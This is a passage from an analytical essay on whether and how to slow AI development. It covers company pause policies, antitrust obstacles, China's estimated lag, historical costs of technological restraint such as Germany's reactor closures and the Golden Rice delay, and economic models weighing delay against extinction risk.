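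The signers asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but they did not ask for an immediate one. Because they volunteered to sign, we can't tell from their number what most employees thought. But they included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, who had more power than almost anyone to slow their own companies and evidently felt the pressure too.

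Anthropic had already changed its rules to account for competition. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The leading team in the race model behaves similarly when every team's ability is public, taking only as much care as its lead allows.

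A promise to pause only when ahead may fail in a close race, when developers are most tempted to cut corners and the danger is greatest. But an unconditional promise would do little good if the company abandoned it under pressure, and dropping it before that happened was at least honest.

Anthropic's later behaviour is evidence against the strongest claims about competition. It began its six-week delay in November without waiting for its rivals to do the same. It had earlier held back its Mythos model from February to June. In a post quoted by Tech Trenches, Amodei said this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic still went public in November, and its shares rose by about 7 percent on the morning the six-week delay made the news, although index funds had to buy them that day anyway.

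Anthropic could withstand these delays partly because it still had new products to sell, having released two updated models on 9 November. Google, meanwhile, launched four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic's experience therefore suggests that a company can survive a delay of weeks, but it is not evidence that one could survive a year without a new model.

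### The government's refusal and the antitrust problem

A law could remove the pressure by slowing every American company equally. President Trump rejected the idea two days after Amodei's September essay, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He also said the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) attributes his refusal to rivalry with China and describes Congress as divided.

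The government preferred voluntary promises. Six companies signed a White House accord in September, and on 3 December they agreed on some deadlines with officials. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company was to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year and have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. These steps might make AI safer, but they do not oblige anyone to slow down. By early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed no new law on the matter, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

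The companies could instead agree among themselves to slow AI development, but such a pact could violate American antitrust law. The Sherman Act forbids competitors to restrain trade unreasonably. If the only two bakeries in a town agree to bake less bread, a court can condemn the deal without considering whether the town would benefit from eating less of it. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court might treat a pact to slow AI development as the same kind of restriction on output, in which case the companies would have little chance of defending it on safety grounds.

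A court might instead apply the rule of reason, weighing the pact's benefits against its harm to competition. The companies would have a better chance of getting this treatment if they shared safety research but each set its own timetable, according to Holland & Knight. But the recommendation drawn from the race model is for a shared timetable. Letting in outside evaluators is legally simpler, because each company can do it alone.

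Few companies would risk a pact while the law is this unclear. The U.S. government withdrew its guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by mid-2026, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. Within days of Amodei's September essay, Loupia's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence* (2026) reported that American antitrust specialists feared an illegal cartel. On 21 September, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) reported on a lawsuit accusing the four companies of coordinating a slowdown at the expense of paying subscribers. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still showed disagreement over whether safety pacts need an antitrust exemption.

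AI companies asked Congress and regulators for an antitrust exemption. The administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out new rivals, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Andrew Ferguson, the head of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies seeking both regulation and an exemption. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, made a similar charge against Amodei's proposed law, arguing that small companies, unlike big ones, could not absorb its fixed costs.

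It is reasonable to be suspicious of a pact among the leading companies to slow down, because it could protect them whether or not they sincerely feared a disaster. But a government that distrusts their motives could set the limits itself and apply them only to the largest developers. If officials refuse either to allow a pact or to set limits, they leave the companies to compete, and the speed of the race doesn't prove that nobody wants to slow down.

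### Whether to stop alone

Amodei calls a full stop infeasible and undesirable for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Only the first reason concerns competition. The other two would still count against a pause even if every country agreed to it and nobody cheated.

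The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. The answer would show whether Amodei objects mainly to the risk from rivals or to losing the benefits of AI. Better inspections could eventually change his mind only if rivalry is his main objection. Mowshowitz also complains that Amodei does not explain how Anthropic would find out that it could no longer build AI safely.

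Amodei thinks competition can even make AI safer, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When people accept a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then become more interested in the practice, he says. The race model omits the possibility that a careful team can attract better staff and so become faster. But Amodei admits that staying ahead, which makes Anthropic's example more powerful, speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz considers this a bad trade because he finds even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

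Häggström objects that the delays are too short. He had first compared Amodei's plan to a driver in fog slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres per hour, but after reading about the 14-day wait, he wrote that he should have said 85 instead of 50. He notes that Amodei wants a law requiring longer waits but will not adopt them unless his rivals must do so too. If each wait were 90 days instead of 14, Häggström's total would rise from 84 days to 540, about a year and a half.

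He thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. This puts him on one side of a debate about whether people at Anthropic and OpenAI should "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). The writer Scott Alexander argued against stopping unilaterally, and Mowshowitz and the programmer Vitalik Buterin criticised Alexander's argument.

The race model gives some support to one team stopping on its own. If five equally able and hostile teams are racing and nobody knows anyone's ability, the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If one of them drops out, it falls to 75 percent. If one of only two teams drops out, the other has no rival and can take full precautions. But the model assumes that all the teams are alike. If the most careful team leaves, the danger could rise, and Anthropic's founders started the company because they thought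 they would be more careful than others. Whether Anthropic should stop depends partly on whether they were right, and they are not impartial judges of that.

A company that stopped might also persuade others to follow. Nobody knows how strong this effect would be, because no leading AI company has tried it.

### How far behind China is

China is the authoritarian state that worries Amodei most. He insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also supports restrictions on selling it advanced chips. The Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, called his proposed slowdown an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance, as quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

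How much the United States could slow down without losing its lead in AI depends on the size of that lead. In December 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese developers were about 6 to 7 months behind, and would be about 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. Following is easier than leading because they can train their models on the answers of American models (distillation), buy older training data cheaply, and copy ideas that Americans have already tested.

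The shorter lag comes mainly from the research group Epoch AI, which found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, based on public release dates. The longer one draws on IFP, an American think tank, which estimated that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, and that this alone should put them about 13 months ahead. IFP also estimated that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months.

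If every doubling of computing power adds the same amount to the lead, a ratio of *R* produces a lead of

3.25 × log₂ *R* months,

which is 13 months when *R* is 16. American companies that gave up half their computing power would thus lose only about three months of their lead. If they gave up three-quarters, they would lose 6.5 months, which is about their whole present lead if China continued to gain as much from following them.

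ChinaTalk argues that China would gain less from an American slowdown, because a slower leader gives its followers less to copy. If each American company held back new models for an extra six months, Chinese companies would also wait roughly six months longer for models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would use up part of the American lead but probably not all of it. The United States could then regulate its own companies without first reaching an agreement with China.

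The estimates are not fully consistent. The author thinks the real lag is about two months longer than the release dates suggest, because American companies often keep their best models private for months. He also suspects that following shortens the lag by more than 6.5 months. With both adjustments, the lag without following would exceed 15 months, which is more than the difference in computing power explains. American companies may have other advantages, such as better researchers, or one of the figures may be off by a few months.

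Even so, the present lag is long enough to weaken some versions of the China objection, since a six-week delay uses up about a fifth of a seven-month lead. But if American companies stopped completely, Chinese companies could reach today's American level in well under a year at their current pace. They would probably advance more slowly after that, because they have much less computing power and would have nobody left to follow. Mowshowitz doubts that China would push the frontier much further. The objection is therefore stronger for people who fear that China will catch up than for people who fear AI more advanced than anything built so far.

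Amodei falls somewhere in between. In September he wrote that an extra "year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. The United States could not get that much time by using up a seven-month lead. The figure of 13 to 14 months seems closer, but Chinese companies would keep what they have already learned if access were cut off now, so the gap would widen only gradually. A delay as long as he wants would therefore probably require China to slow down too.

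Several things could make the American lead shorter than estimated. Chinese companies could get more chips by smuggling them, renting them abroad or making better ones at home. If they had half as much computing power as American companies, the formula would give a lead of only about three months. A spy who stole a finished model could wipe out the lead on that model at once. Chinese companies might also find much more efficient methods, though Epoch's Anson Ho sees little reason to expect companies with less computing power to find them sooner.

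American companies have also made distillation harder by hiding their models' full reasoning and trying to detect copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the amount of data copied by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways around its defences. If the defences last, China will depend less on new American models, so withholding them will slow China less. But China should also fall further behind, so the Americans could slow down for longer before it caught up.

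China's average lag behind the United States may be a poor guide to its lag in the most dangerous abilities. ChinaTalk thinks China is closest in coding. An American company can hide a model's reasoning, but customers still see the code it writes and can check whether it works, so a rival can train on it. In February Anthropic disclosed that Chinese companies had made about 16 million exchanges with its models to copy them. About 13 million came from MiniMax, which concentrated on coding. A model that codes well enough could help build its own successor, and the Chinese companies might then no longer need to follow anyone.

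## What restraint costs

Slowing an invention may harm a country even if it doesn't fall behind its rivals, because people go without the benefits the invention would have brought.

### Wrongful approval and wrongful refusal

Anyone who approves inventions can wrongly approve a harmful one or wrongly refuse a useful one. A delay has the same effect as a refusal while it lasts. Officials can make wrongful approvals rarer by requiring more proof or more votes, but they will then also refuse more useful inventions. *Risk, Courts, and Agencies* describes the aim as minimizing the sum of the costs of risk and the costs of avoiding it. It adds that fairness matters, so the rule with the lowest total may still be bad if the same people always bear the danger.

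The victims of a wrongful approval are much easier to see than the victims of a wrongful delay. If a new heart drug kills 100 patients, their families can name the drug, sue its maker and talk to reporters. Suppose instead that officials delay a good heart drug for two years, when it would have saved 500 patients a year. A thousand people die, but their death certificates list only heart disease, and no family can tell whether the drug would have saved its own relative. A writer for Cato Unbound calls this an "invisible graveyard". The difference in visibility helps explain why regulators get more blame for bad approvals than for bad refusals.

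A wrongful refusal also prevents people from gathering the evidence that would correct it. Doctors report the side effects of drugs they prescribe, so officials can withdraw a bad one, but nobody can report the recoveries a refused drug would have produced unless another country approves it.

But the number of unseen victims is easy to exaggerate. The people who count them often want the invention approved, and most inventions disappoint. Only 75 of the 1,091 Canadian inventions discussed earlier reached the market. Any estimate of the harm done by a refusal therefore depends on assumptions about what would otherwise have happened, which researchers call a counterfactual.

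### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that avoiding risks could make people less safe. One of his examples was jogging, which raises the chance of a heart attack during the run but lowers it overall. In *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky (1988) argued that societies also become safer by trying things, making mistakes and learning from them. He objected to "trial without error", the demand that inventors solve a technology's problems before anyone uses it, because he thought people learn to avoid large mistakes by making small ones.

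He distinguished two strategies, anticipation and resilience. Anticipation means preventing a particular harm, as when a town builds a wall against floods. Resilience means being able to recover from whatever happens, as when the town keeps savings and trains a rescue team. In an article for Econlib, Aaron and Adam Wildavsky explain that anticipation works only if people know what harm to expect, how likely it is and how to prevent it without making things worse. Resilience needs much less foresight, but it needs wealth, knowledge and organisation, which societies build by taking risks.

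The case for restraint starts from the premise that people foresee little, and Joy thought they should hold back for that reason. Wildavsky used the same premise to argue against restraint. He thought that people with so little foresight will usually ban the wrong things, so they should prepare for surprises instead.

He also argued that richer people are safer because they can afford better food, housing and medical care. In the United States, deaths from tuberculosis fell from about 185 per 100,000 people a year in the early 1900s to 0.3 in 2003. The Econlib article cites the lawyer Peter Huber's claim that a 15 percent rise in income protects a 45-year-old factory worker as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. If that is right, an expensive safety rule can kill people by making them poorer. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World*, Wildavsky's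 work suggested that such rules must, at a minimum, save more people than they kill.

In a review of the book, Katzman (1988) agreed that wealth had made people safer on average but doubted that a small increase in wealth always would. Utah was poorer than Nevada, yet its people lived much longer, probably because of their habits. Rich countries also tend to have more safety rules than poor ones, so their good health doesn't prove that fewer rules would make them healthier. Katzman thought good management needed both anticipation and resilience.

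Wildavsky's case for resilience depends on people surviving to recover, so he accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. His argument is therefore strongest for the many inventions whose failures people can survive. For three of these inventions, there are fairly detailed estimates of the losses caused by restraint.

### Closing Germany's reactors

Germany had 17 nuclear reactors at the time of the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011. It closed eight that year and two more by 2017. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, asked what would have happened if Germany had kept those ten reactors open.

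They trained a model to predict how much electricity each power station would produce in each hour, given demand, the weather, fuel prices and the station's features. They then compared its predictions with and without the closures. Nuclear output was about 53 terawatt-hours a year lower with the closures, roughly a tenth of the country's electricity. Hard coal stations replaced 28.5 terawatt-hours of this, imports about 10 and gas about 8.

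In this draft of the study, the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. The researchers valued each life at $7.9 million, which put the cost of the deaths at $8.7 billion a year. They then added higher running costs, extra carbon dioxide and illness, and subtracted $0.2 billion for the nuclear accidents and waste that Germany avoided, for a total of about $12.2 billion a year.

Some of these figures depend heavily on the method. Valuing each life at $3 million reduced the total to $6.4 billion. Using readings from pollution monitors near the power stations instead of reported emissions halved the cost of the deaths, to $4.3 billion.

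They also asked how likely a nuclear accident would have to be to justify the closures. At $12 billion a year for 21 years, the closures would cost about $250 billion. An accident like Fukushima might cost $750 billion, so the closures would be justified only if Germany had at least a one in three chance of such an accident in that time without them. They cite an estimate that such an accident has an even chance of happening somewhere in the world every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4 percent of the world's reactors, so its own chance over 21 years comes to about 1 percent at most.

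The published version of the study, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, 2022), gave a lower cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. That would reduce the break-even chance of an accident, but not close to 1 percent.

The main dispute is over what Germany would have done if it had kept its reactors open. Morris (2019), in *Renewables replace nuclear and lower emissions simultaneously*, pointed out that German wind and solar power grew by about 92 terawatt-hours from 2010 to 2018, while nuclear power fell by about 65. Critics reply that Germany could have used the new wind and solar power to close coal stations instead. Morris answers that Germany might never have built the new wind and solar if the reactors had stayed open, and notes that Germans had made this argument before the closures.

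Jarvis and colleagues partly answered this objection. After deciding on the closures, Germany raised its 2020 target for renewable electricity from 30 to 35 percent, a difference of about 30 terawatt-hours. Crediting the closures with that much extra renewable power lowered their cost estimate only from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion. But if the closures caused most of the growth in wind and solar, as Morris's argument suggests, the cost would be much smaller and might disappear. Better data on power stations cannot settle this, because the answer depends on what German politicians would have done if the reactors had stayed open.

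Loiacono, Rizzo and Secomandi (2025), in *Nuclear phase-out can we catch up on CO2 emissions?*, compared Germany's carbon dioxide emissions with those of a "synthetic" Germany built from other countries' data, without modelling power stations. Emissions from fossil fuels fell more slowly in the real Germany at first, but the gap narrowed as renewables grew and was gone by 2023. That supports both sides, because the nuclear closures caused extra emissions for years but not permanently.

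Other estimates vary widely. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* estimates 5,800 avoidable deaths, while the campaign group WePlanet estimates 19,200. WePlanet attributed 98 percent of the replacement electricity to coal, far more than Jarvis and colleagues did. The number of deaths is uncertain, but it is hard to arrive at an estimate of zero for the early years.

In a 2015 survey, 81 percent of Germans supported the closures. *Out of phase* (Deschenes 2022) suggests this is partly because people can easily picture a nuclear accident, whereas nobody can trace a particular death to the smoke from a particular power station.

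### Delaying Golden Rice

Golden Rice is the engineered rice that Joy thought was probably a good thing. Two added genes make its grains produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. Developers had a prototype in 1999 and expected the first commercial varieties by 2002, but no country had approved the rice by 2013.

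Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated that India lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life because of a ten-year delay in growing the rice. They compared a start in 2002, with farmers adopting the rice slowly at first and then faster, to a start in 2012. They took the likely health benefits from the pessimistic scenario in earlier research. The estimate counts each later year as worth about 3 percent less than the one before, and without that adjustment the loss is 2 million years.

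They then worked out how worried the Indian government must have been for waiting to make sense. Let *N* be the value of the rice, $2.76 billion, and *G* the harm that officials feared from approving it. Approving at once is worth *N* − *G*. If officials wait, they find out whether the fear is justified, and they approve the rice only if it is not. Waiting is therefore worth

*k* × *N* × *h* / (*h* + *d*),

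where *k* is the chance that the fear is groundless, *h* is the chance each year that the answer arrives and *d* is the yearly discount for delay. Wesseler and Zilberman set *k* at a half, *h* at 0.1, so that the answer takes ten years on average, and *d* at about 0.03. Waiting was then worth $1.07 billion, so it was the better choice only if *G* was above $1.7 billion, or about $199 million a year over ten years.

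Nobody measured that fear directly, and the calculation assumes that officials were weighing costs and benefits in this way. Wesseler and Zilberman also let *G* cover anything that made officials hesitate, including worries about re-election. The $199 million is therefore better evidence of political pressure than of danger. The model may also explain why the pressure worked. When an answer seems likely soon, waiting seems to do little harm, so opponents gain most by raising new doubts just before a decision.

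The Golden Rice estimate of lives lost has a weaker counterfactual than the German estimate, because the coal stations existed and had hourly records, while no country had grown Golden Rice commercially. It assumes the rice would have been ready in 2002 and that people would have eaten it. But breeders later developed lines with much more beta-carotene than the prototype, so some of the delay may have improved the crop.

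Opponents also dispute that the rice was the best remedy. EcoNexus (2003) called it a diversion from cheap ways to improve people's diets and noted that nobody had yet tested its safety. Wesseler and Zilberman answer that other remedies had existed for years without solving the problem. The Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy's *Missing the story on Golden Rice* argues that the real dispute is about who controls the technology and what farmers can grow. That is a reasonable worry, but it can't be resolved by counting healthy years or testing the rice's safety. In *Golden Rice* (2017), a reply to critics, Wesseler and Zilberman kept their main conclusion that misguided regulation had caused the loss of millions of years of healthy life.

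### Refusing to infect volunteers

Researchers usually test a vaccine by giving it to thousands of people and waiting for some of them to catch the disease. In a human challenge trial they deliberately infect the volunteers, so they get an answer much sooner. They ran at least 60 of these trials between 1970 and 2018, but nobody ran one for a covid vaccine until regulators had approved several covid vaccines.

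AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* estimates that faster use of these trials could have brought covid vaccines forward by a few months, saving trillions of dollars and hundreds of thousands or millions of lives. Elsewhere, the group says only that the trials might have saved "more than a month".

An estimate of this kind assumes that the vaccine arrives earlier and counts the deaths in the time gained. The Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites another study, which estimated a gain of one to eight months and 720,000 to 5.76 million years of life. The larger figure is exactly eight times the smaller, so the researchers apparently assumed that each month gained would save the same number of years. But a vaccination campaign saves fewer people in its first months than in later ones, because few doses are available at the start.

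Hot Air's *How many lives has bioethics cost* (2021) argues that a laboratory could have made the roughly 100 doses needed for a trial within days, and that good evidence could have arrived by February or March 2020. It concedes that companies would still have needed months to produce enough for everyone. The gain therefore depends on how much sooner companies would have expanded production, which the trial could have encouraged but not guaranteed. Even a small gain would have mattered, since covid killed about 28,000 people a day on average.

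One objection to a challenge trial is that it could kill a volunteer. People would know who she was and see her parents grieve, while most of the people the trial saved would never know it had saved them. Some people think that deliberately infecting a healthy person is wrong even if she agrees, and no estimate of lives saved will change their minds.

### Indirect costs

Restraint can do harm beyond the loss of the invention, for example by leaving people exposed to a danger that the invention would have reduced. There is good evidence for this, including the German coal deaths. Jarvis and colleagues also cite research on Japan, where closing reactors after Fukushima made electricity more expensive, so people used less of it and more of them died in very cold weather. For larger dangers, such as a future plague that an abandoned technology might have stopped, there is only argument, because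 nobody can count deaths that have not happened.

Another worry is that progress will jump when a pause ends. Suppose developers normally double the size of their AI models every six months, and a two-year pause stops them from training models but not from buying chips. When it ends, they could go straight to a model 16 times as large, skipping three sizes at which they might have found faults. This possible effect has not been measured, and the rules for ending the pause could prevent such a jump. The biologists at Asilomar resumed their work under precautions that matched the danger of each experiment, and a government could likewise require developers to increase model size in steps.

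Nuclear power suggests that restraint can slow later progress rather than cause a sudden jump. According to AI Impacts, the cost of building nuclear plants at first fell by a constant fraction with each doubling of capacity. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced the number of plants and small experiments, so engineers learned more slowly how to build cheaply and safely. A jump is therefore likely only if preparations continue while the final step is paused. Pausing the preparations too would keep people from gaining experience, much as Wildavsky feared.

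Research may also move to less careful places, though the evidence is mixed. Germany's electricity imports show that production can shift across a border, but buying power from a neighbour is much easier than rebuilding a research industry there. Nuclear power innovation did not simply move abroad, as discussed earlier. The Soviet Union expanded its germ weapons programme after the United States gave up its own, but that was a rival continuing its own work rather than scientists moving there. AI Impacts suggests that attitudes to a technology are usually local, but that scientists can spread a taboo internationally, as they did with geoengineering.

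Finally, restraint can give power to regulators and to companies that already dominate a market. The evidence is stronger for the companies. According to Jarvis and colleagues, Germany's reactor closures increased yearly profits at its hard coal stations by 64 percent and at stations burning lignite, a dirtier coal, by 17 percent. The four large companies that owned the reactors opposed the closures, but their coal and gas stations partly offset their losses. Companies can therefore profit from a rule meant to protect the public, though this doesn't show that coal companies caused the policy.

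The claim that regulators gather power rests mostly on argument rather than evidence. An agency that has the power to block an invention can demand concessions from its maker, and it has little reason to give up that power when the danger passes. But the NIH relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA within a few years, so regulators don't always hold on to their power. The worst case, a world police force that nobody could remove, remains hypothetical.

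### Whether the losses were recoverable

A defender of restraint can accept most of these estimates and still want to restrict the most dangerous technologies. She can argue that the losses were recoverable and came from restricting technologies that could not have ended civilisation.

The defender of restraint calls its harms recoverable, but that word is hard to apply to children who died. Wesseler and Zilberman calculate that 74 percent of the health benefits of Golden Rice came from preventing deaths and other permanent harm. The defender must mean that society can recover, even though the victims cannot. In that sense she is right, and these harms differ from human extinction, which no one could correct afterward. India could still approve the rice, Germany's extra emissions were gone by 2023, and researchers can use challenge trials in the next pandemic.

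Her point about civilisation is even stronger. A restriction that causes 1,100 deaths a year still saves more people than it kills, on average, if it removes a yearly chance of about one in 7 million that everyone now alive will die. No plausible reactor accident could kill everyone, so Germany got no such benefit from closing its reactors.

But supporters of nearly any restriction could use that arithmetic, because a one in 7 million chance is so small that nobody could disprove their claim to be removing it. Her reply works only if people can tell beforehand which technologies could end civilisation.

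In two of the three cases, people could roughly estimate the worst harm in advance. By 2011, Chernobyl and Fukushima had shown roughly how bad a reactor accident can be. The danger grows roughly in proportion to the number of plants, so a country can stop building long before the total becomes catastrophic. In challenge trials, infecting a hundred volunteers under supervision could hardly have worsened a pandemic that was already infecting millions.

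Golden Rice is a less clear case. Like other modified crops, it could breed with other plants and spread, so Taleb and colleagues' rule would class it as dangerous. A rule that also required a plausible way for the harm to end civilisation would not, since nobody has explained how beta-carotene in rice could do that. The second rule gives a better answer here, but it would have allowed CFCs in 1930.

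Recombinant DNA is a harder test. In 1974 a careful official could reasonably have considered it a grave danger, but a permanent ban would have deprived people with diabetes of the insulin that bacteria now make. The seven-month pause did very little harm by comparison.

In his 1988 review, Katzman wrote that pessimists might think it was too early to judge nuclear weapons, genetically engineered microorganisms and CFCs. Nuclear weapons still belong on such a list, and CFCs belonged on it then, although chemists had already identified their danger. "Genetically engineered microorganisms" was much too broad a category, because it covered both the bacteria that make insulin and any future germ designed to kill. Restricting particular designs, as Kurzweil preferred, would give up fewer benefits than restricting a whole field, but it would be harder to enforce because inspectors would have to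 tell similar-looking experiments apart.

AI is difficult to sort for a different reason. AI Impacts notes that the risk from AI may grow with use, like that of nuclear waste, but that a single powerful system might instead endanger the whole world. If so, restrictions as effective as those on nuclear power would still not be enough. A writer for the American Enterprise Institute used Wildavsky's argument against SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, objecting that the bill seemed to assume a government committee could choose the right safety measures. That is a good objection to detailed rules for ordinary software, whose makers can repair their mistakes. It is weaker against a rule that covers only systems whose first serious failure might be impossible to recover from, though someone would still have to identify those systems before one failed.

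## How delay and danger are weighed in models

Suppose a technology could end illness and old age but might instead kill everyone. Waiting a year gives people time to make it safer, but some of those alive today will die before it arrives. Economists and philosophers have built models to weigh those deaths against the risk of killing everyone.

### A break-even sum

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) puts worldwide deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. That is roughly 0.75 percent of everyone alive. If superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, delaying it by a year benefits people now alive only if the delay cuts the chance that it kills everyone by more than about 0.75 percentage points, for example from 10 percent to less than 9.25 percent.

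The exact figure is slightly lower. Let *m* be the share of people who die each year, *p* the chance of catastrophe if people launch the technology now, and *q* the chance if they wait a year. Launching now leaves a fraction 1 − *p* of people alive on average, and waiting leaves (1 − *m*)(1 − *q*). Waiting is better if

*p* − *q* > *m*(1 − *q*).

If *q* is 50 percent, the delay has to cut the risk by only about 0.4 percentage points, because half of those who die during the wait would have died in the catastrophe anyway.

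The sum depends on several assumptions:

- The technology ends all deaths, for everybody, as soon as it arrives.
- Only people now alive count, and they all count equally.
- Nothing else is likely to wipe out humanity during the wait.
- The technology still arrives when the wait is over.

The answer depends heavily on the first two assumptions. Suppose people have 40 years left on average and the technology adds only 20. Each person who dies during a year's delay then loses 20 years, while everyone loses 60 in a catastrophe, so the break-even figure falls by two-thirds.

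| Who counts | What the technology does | Cut in risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone now alive | Ends all deaths | 0.75 points |
| Everyone now alive | Adds 20 years to each life | 0.25 points |
| Everyone now alive and 100 billion future people | Ends all deaths | 0.06 points |
| One healthy 20-year-old in a rich country | Ends all deaths | 0.07 points |

The last row shows a conflict of interests that the average hides. A patient with a 10 percent chance of dying this year should want the technology now unless a year's delay would cut the technology's risk by nearly 10 percentage points. For the 20-year-old, a much smaller reduction would justify the wait.

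### Growth against extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, began with a technology that makes people richer instead of saving their lives. He supposed that AI makes consumption grow at a rate *g* of 10 percent a year, about five times the usual American rate, but carries a chance *δ* of human extinction each year. If consumption starts at *c*₀ and people use the AI for *T* years,

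consumption = *c*₀ × *e*ᵍᵀ and the chance of survival = *e*⁻ᵟᵀ.

Let *u*(*c*) be how good life is when a person consumes *c*, with death counting as zero, and let *u*′(*c*) be the improvement from a little more consumption. One more year of AI adds about *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*) to the value of life, but it also brings a chance *δ* of losing *u*(*c*) altogether. People should stop when the gain and the expected loss are equal, which happens when

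*v*(*c*) = *g* / *δ*, where *v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*)).

Here *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones valued a year of an American's life at about $250,000 and put yearly consumption at about $40,000, which makes *v* roughly 6. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, *g*/*δ* is 5, which is already below *v*, so people should never switch the AI on. If the risk is 1 percent, *g*/*δ* is 10, and they should use it until they are rich enough for *v* to reach 10.

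How long that takes depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer. A second bathroom makes a family's life easier, but a ninth hardly matters. Economists describe this with a number usually written *γ*. Consumption, *c*, is measured so that today's level is 1. If *γ* is 1, *u* is 6 + log *c*, and every doubling of consumption improves life by about 0.7. If *γ* is 2, *u* is 7 − 1/*c*. The first doubling then adds 0.5, the second adds 0.25, and no amount of consumption can raise *u* above 7.

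With a yearly risk of 1 percent, Jones got these results:

| *γ* | Years of using the AI | Rise in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

Two people who agree about the growth and the danger can therefore disagree about whether a one in three chance of extinction is worth taking. Income also affects the choice. If *γ* is 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American has a *v* of only 2.5, so she should accept the AI even at a yearly risk of 2 percent, a risk the average American should refuse.

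In a second model, Jones replaced the yearly risk with a single one, which people face when they adopt the AI. If they never adopt it, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. Let *U* be the total value of everyone's life, now and later, with later years counting for less. The highest risk worth taking is then

1 − *U*(without AI) / *U*(with AI).

| *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth, half the deaths |
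|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 5% | 29% | 7% | 30% |
| 3 | 2% | 27% | 3% | 27% |

When *γ* is 2, even infinite wealth justifies surprisingly little risk of extinction. It raises *u* from 6 to 7, which would be worth a 14 percent chance of extinction if people could not get richer any other way. But ordinary growth will bring half of that gain anyway, so the acceptable risk is 7 percent.

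Longer life makes a much bigger difference than extra money, because in this model extra years do not lose value the way extra money does. Halving the death rate from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Jones discounted later years by 1 percent a year on top of the death rate, so the total discount falls from 2 percent to 1.5 percent. That makes the future worth a third more and justifies a risk of 25 percent even if nobody gets richer.

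Jones also tried giving later years much more weight. With *γ* at 2, the acceptable risk in exchange for infinite wealth fell from 7 percent to 3, since there was more future to lose. But if the AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk rose to 91 percent, since every later generation would live longer too.

That last figure is misleading as advice about when to launch, because the model compares adopting the AI now with never adopting it. Jones acknowledged that waiting for the risk to fall might be better. On the same figures, waiting ten years would be better than launching now even if it lowered the risk only from 90 percent to 89 percent. Giving more weight to the future makes people more eager to have the technology eventually, but also more willing to wait for a safer version.

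Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to allow pauses. According to a correction of August 2025, an error in the code had hidden some cases where pausing was the best choice. So models of danger can contain the same kinds of mistakes as safety reports. Jones himself called his yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent "completely made up".

### Learning before it is too late to go back

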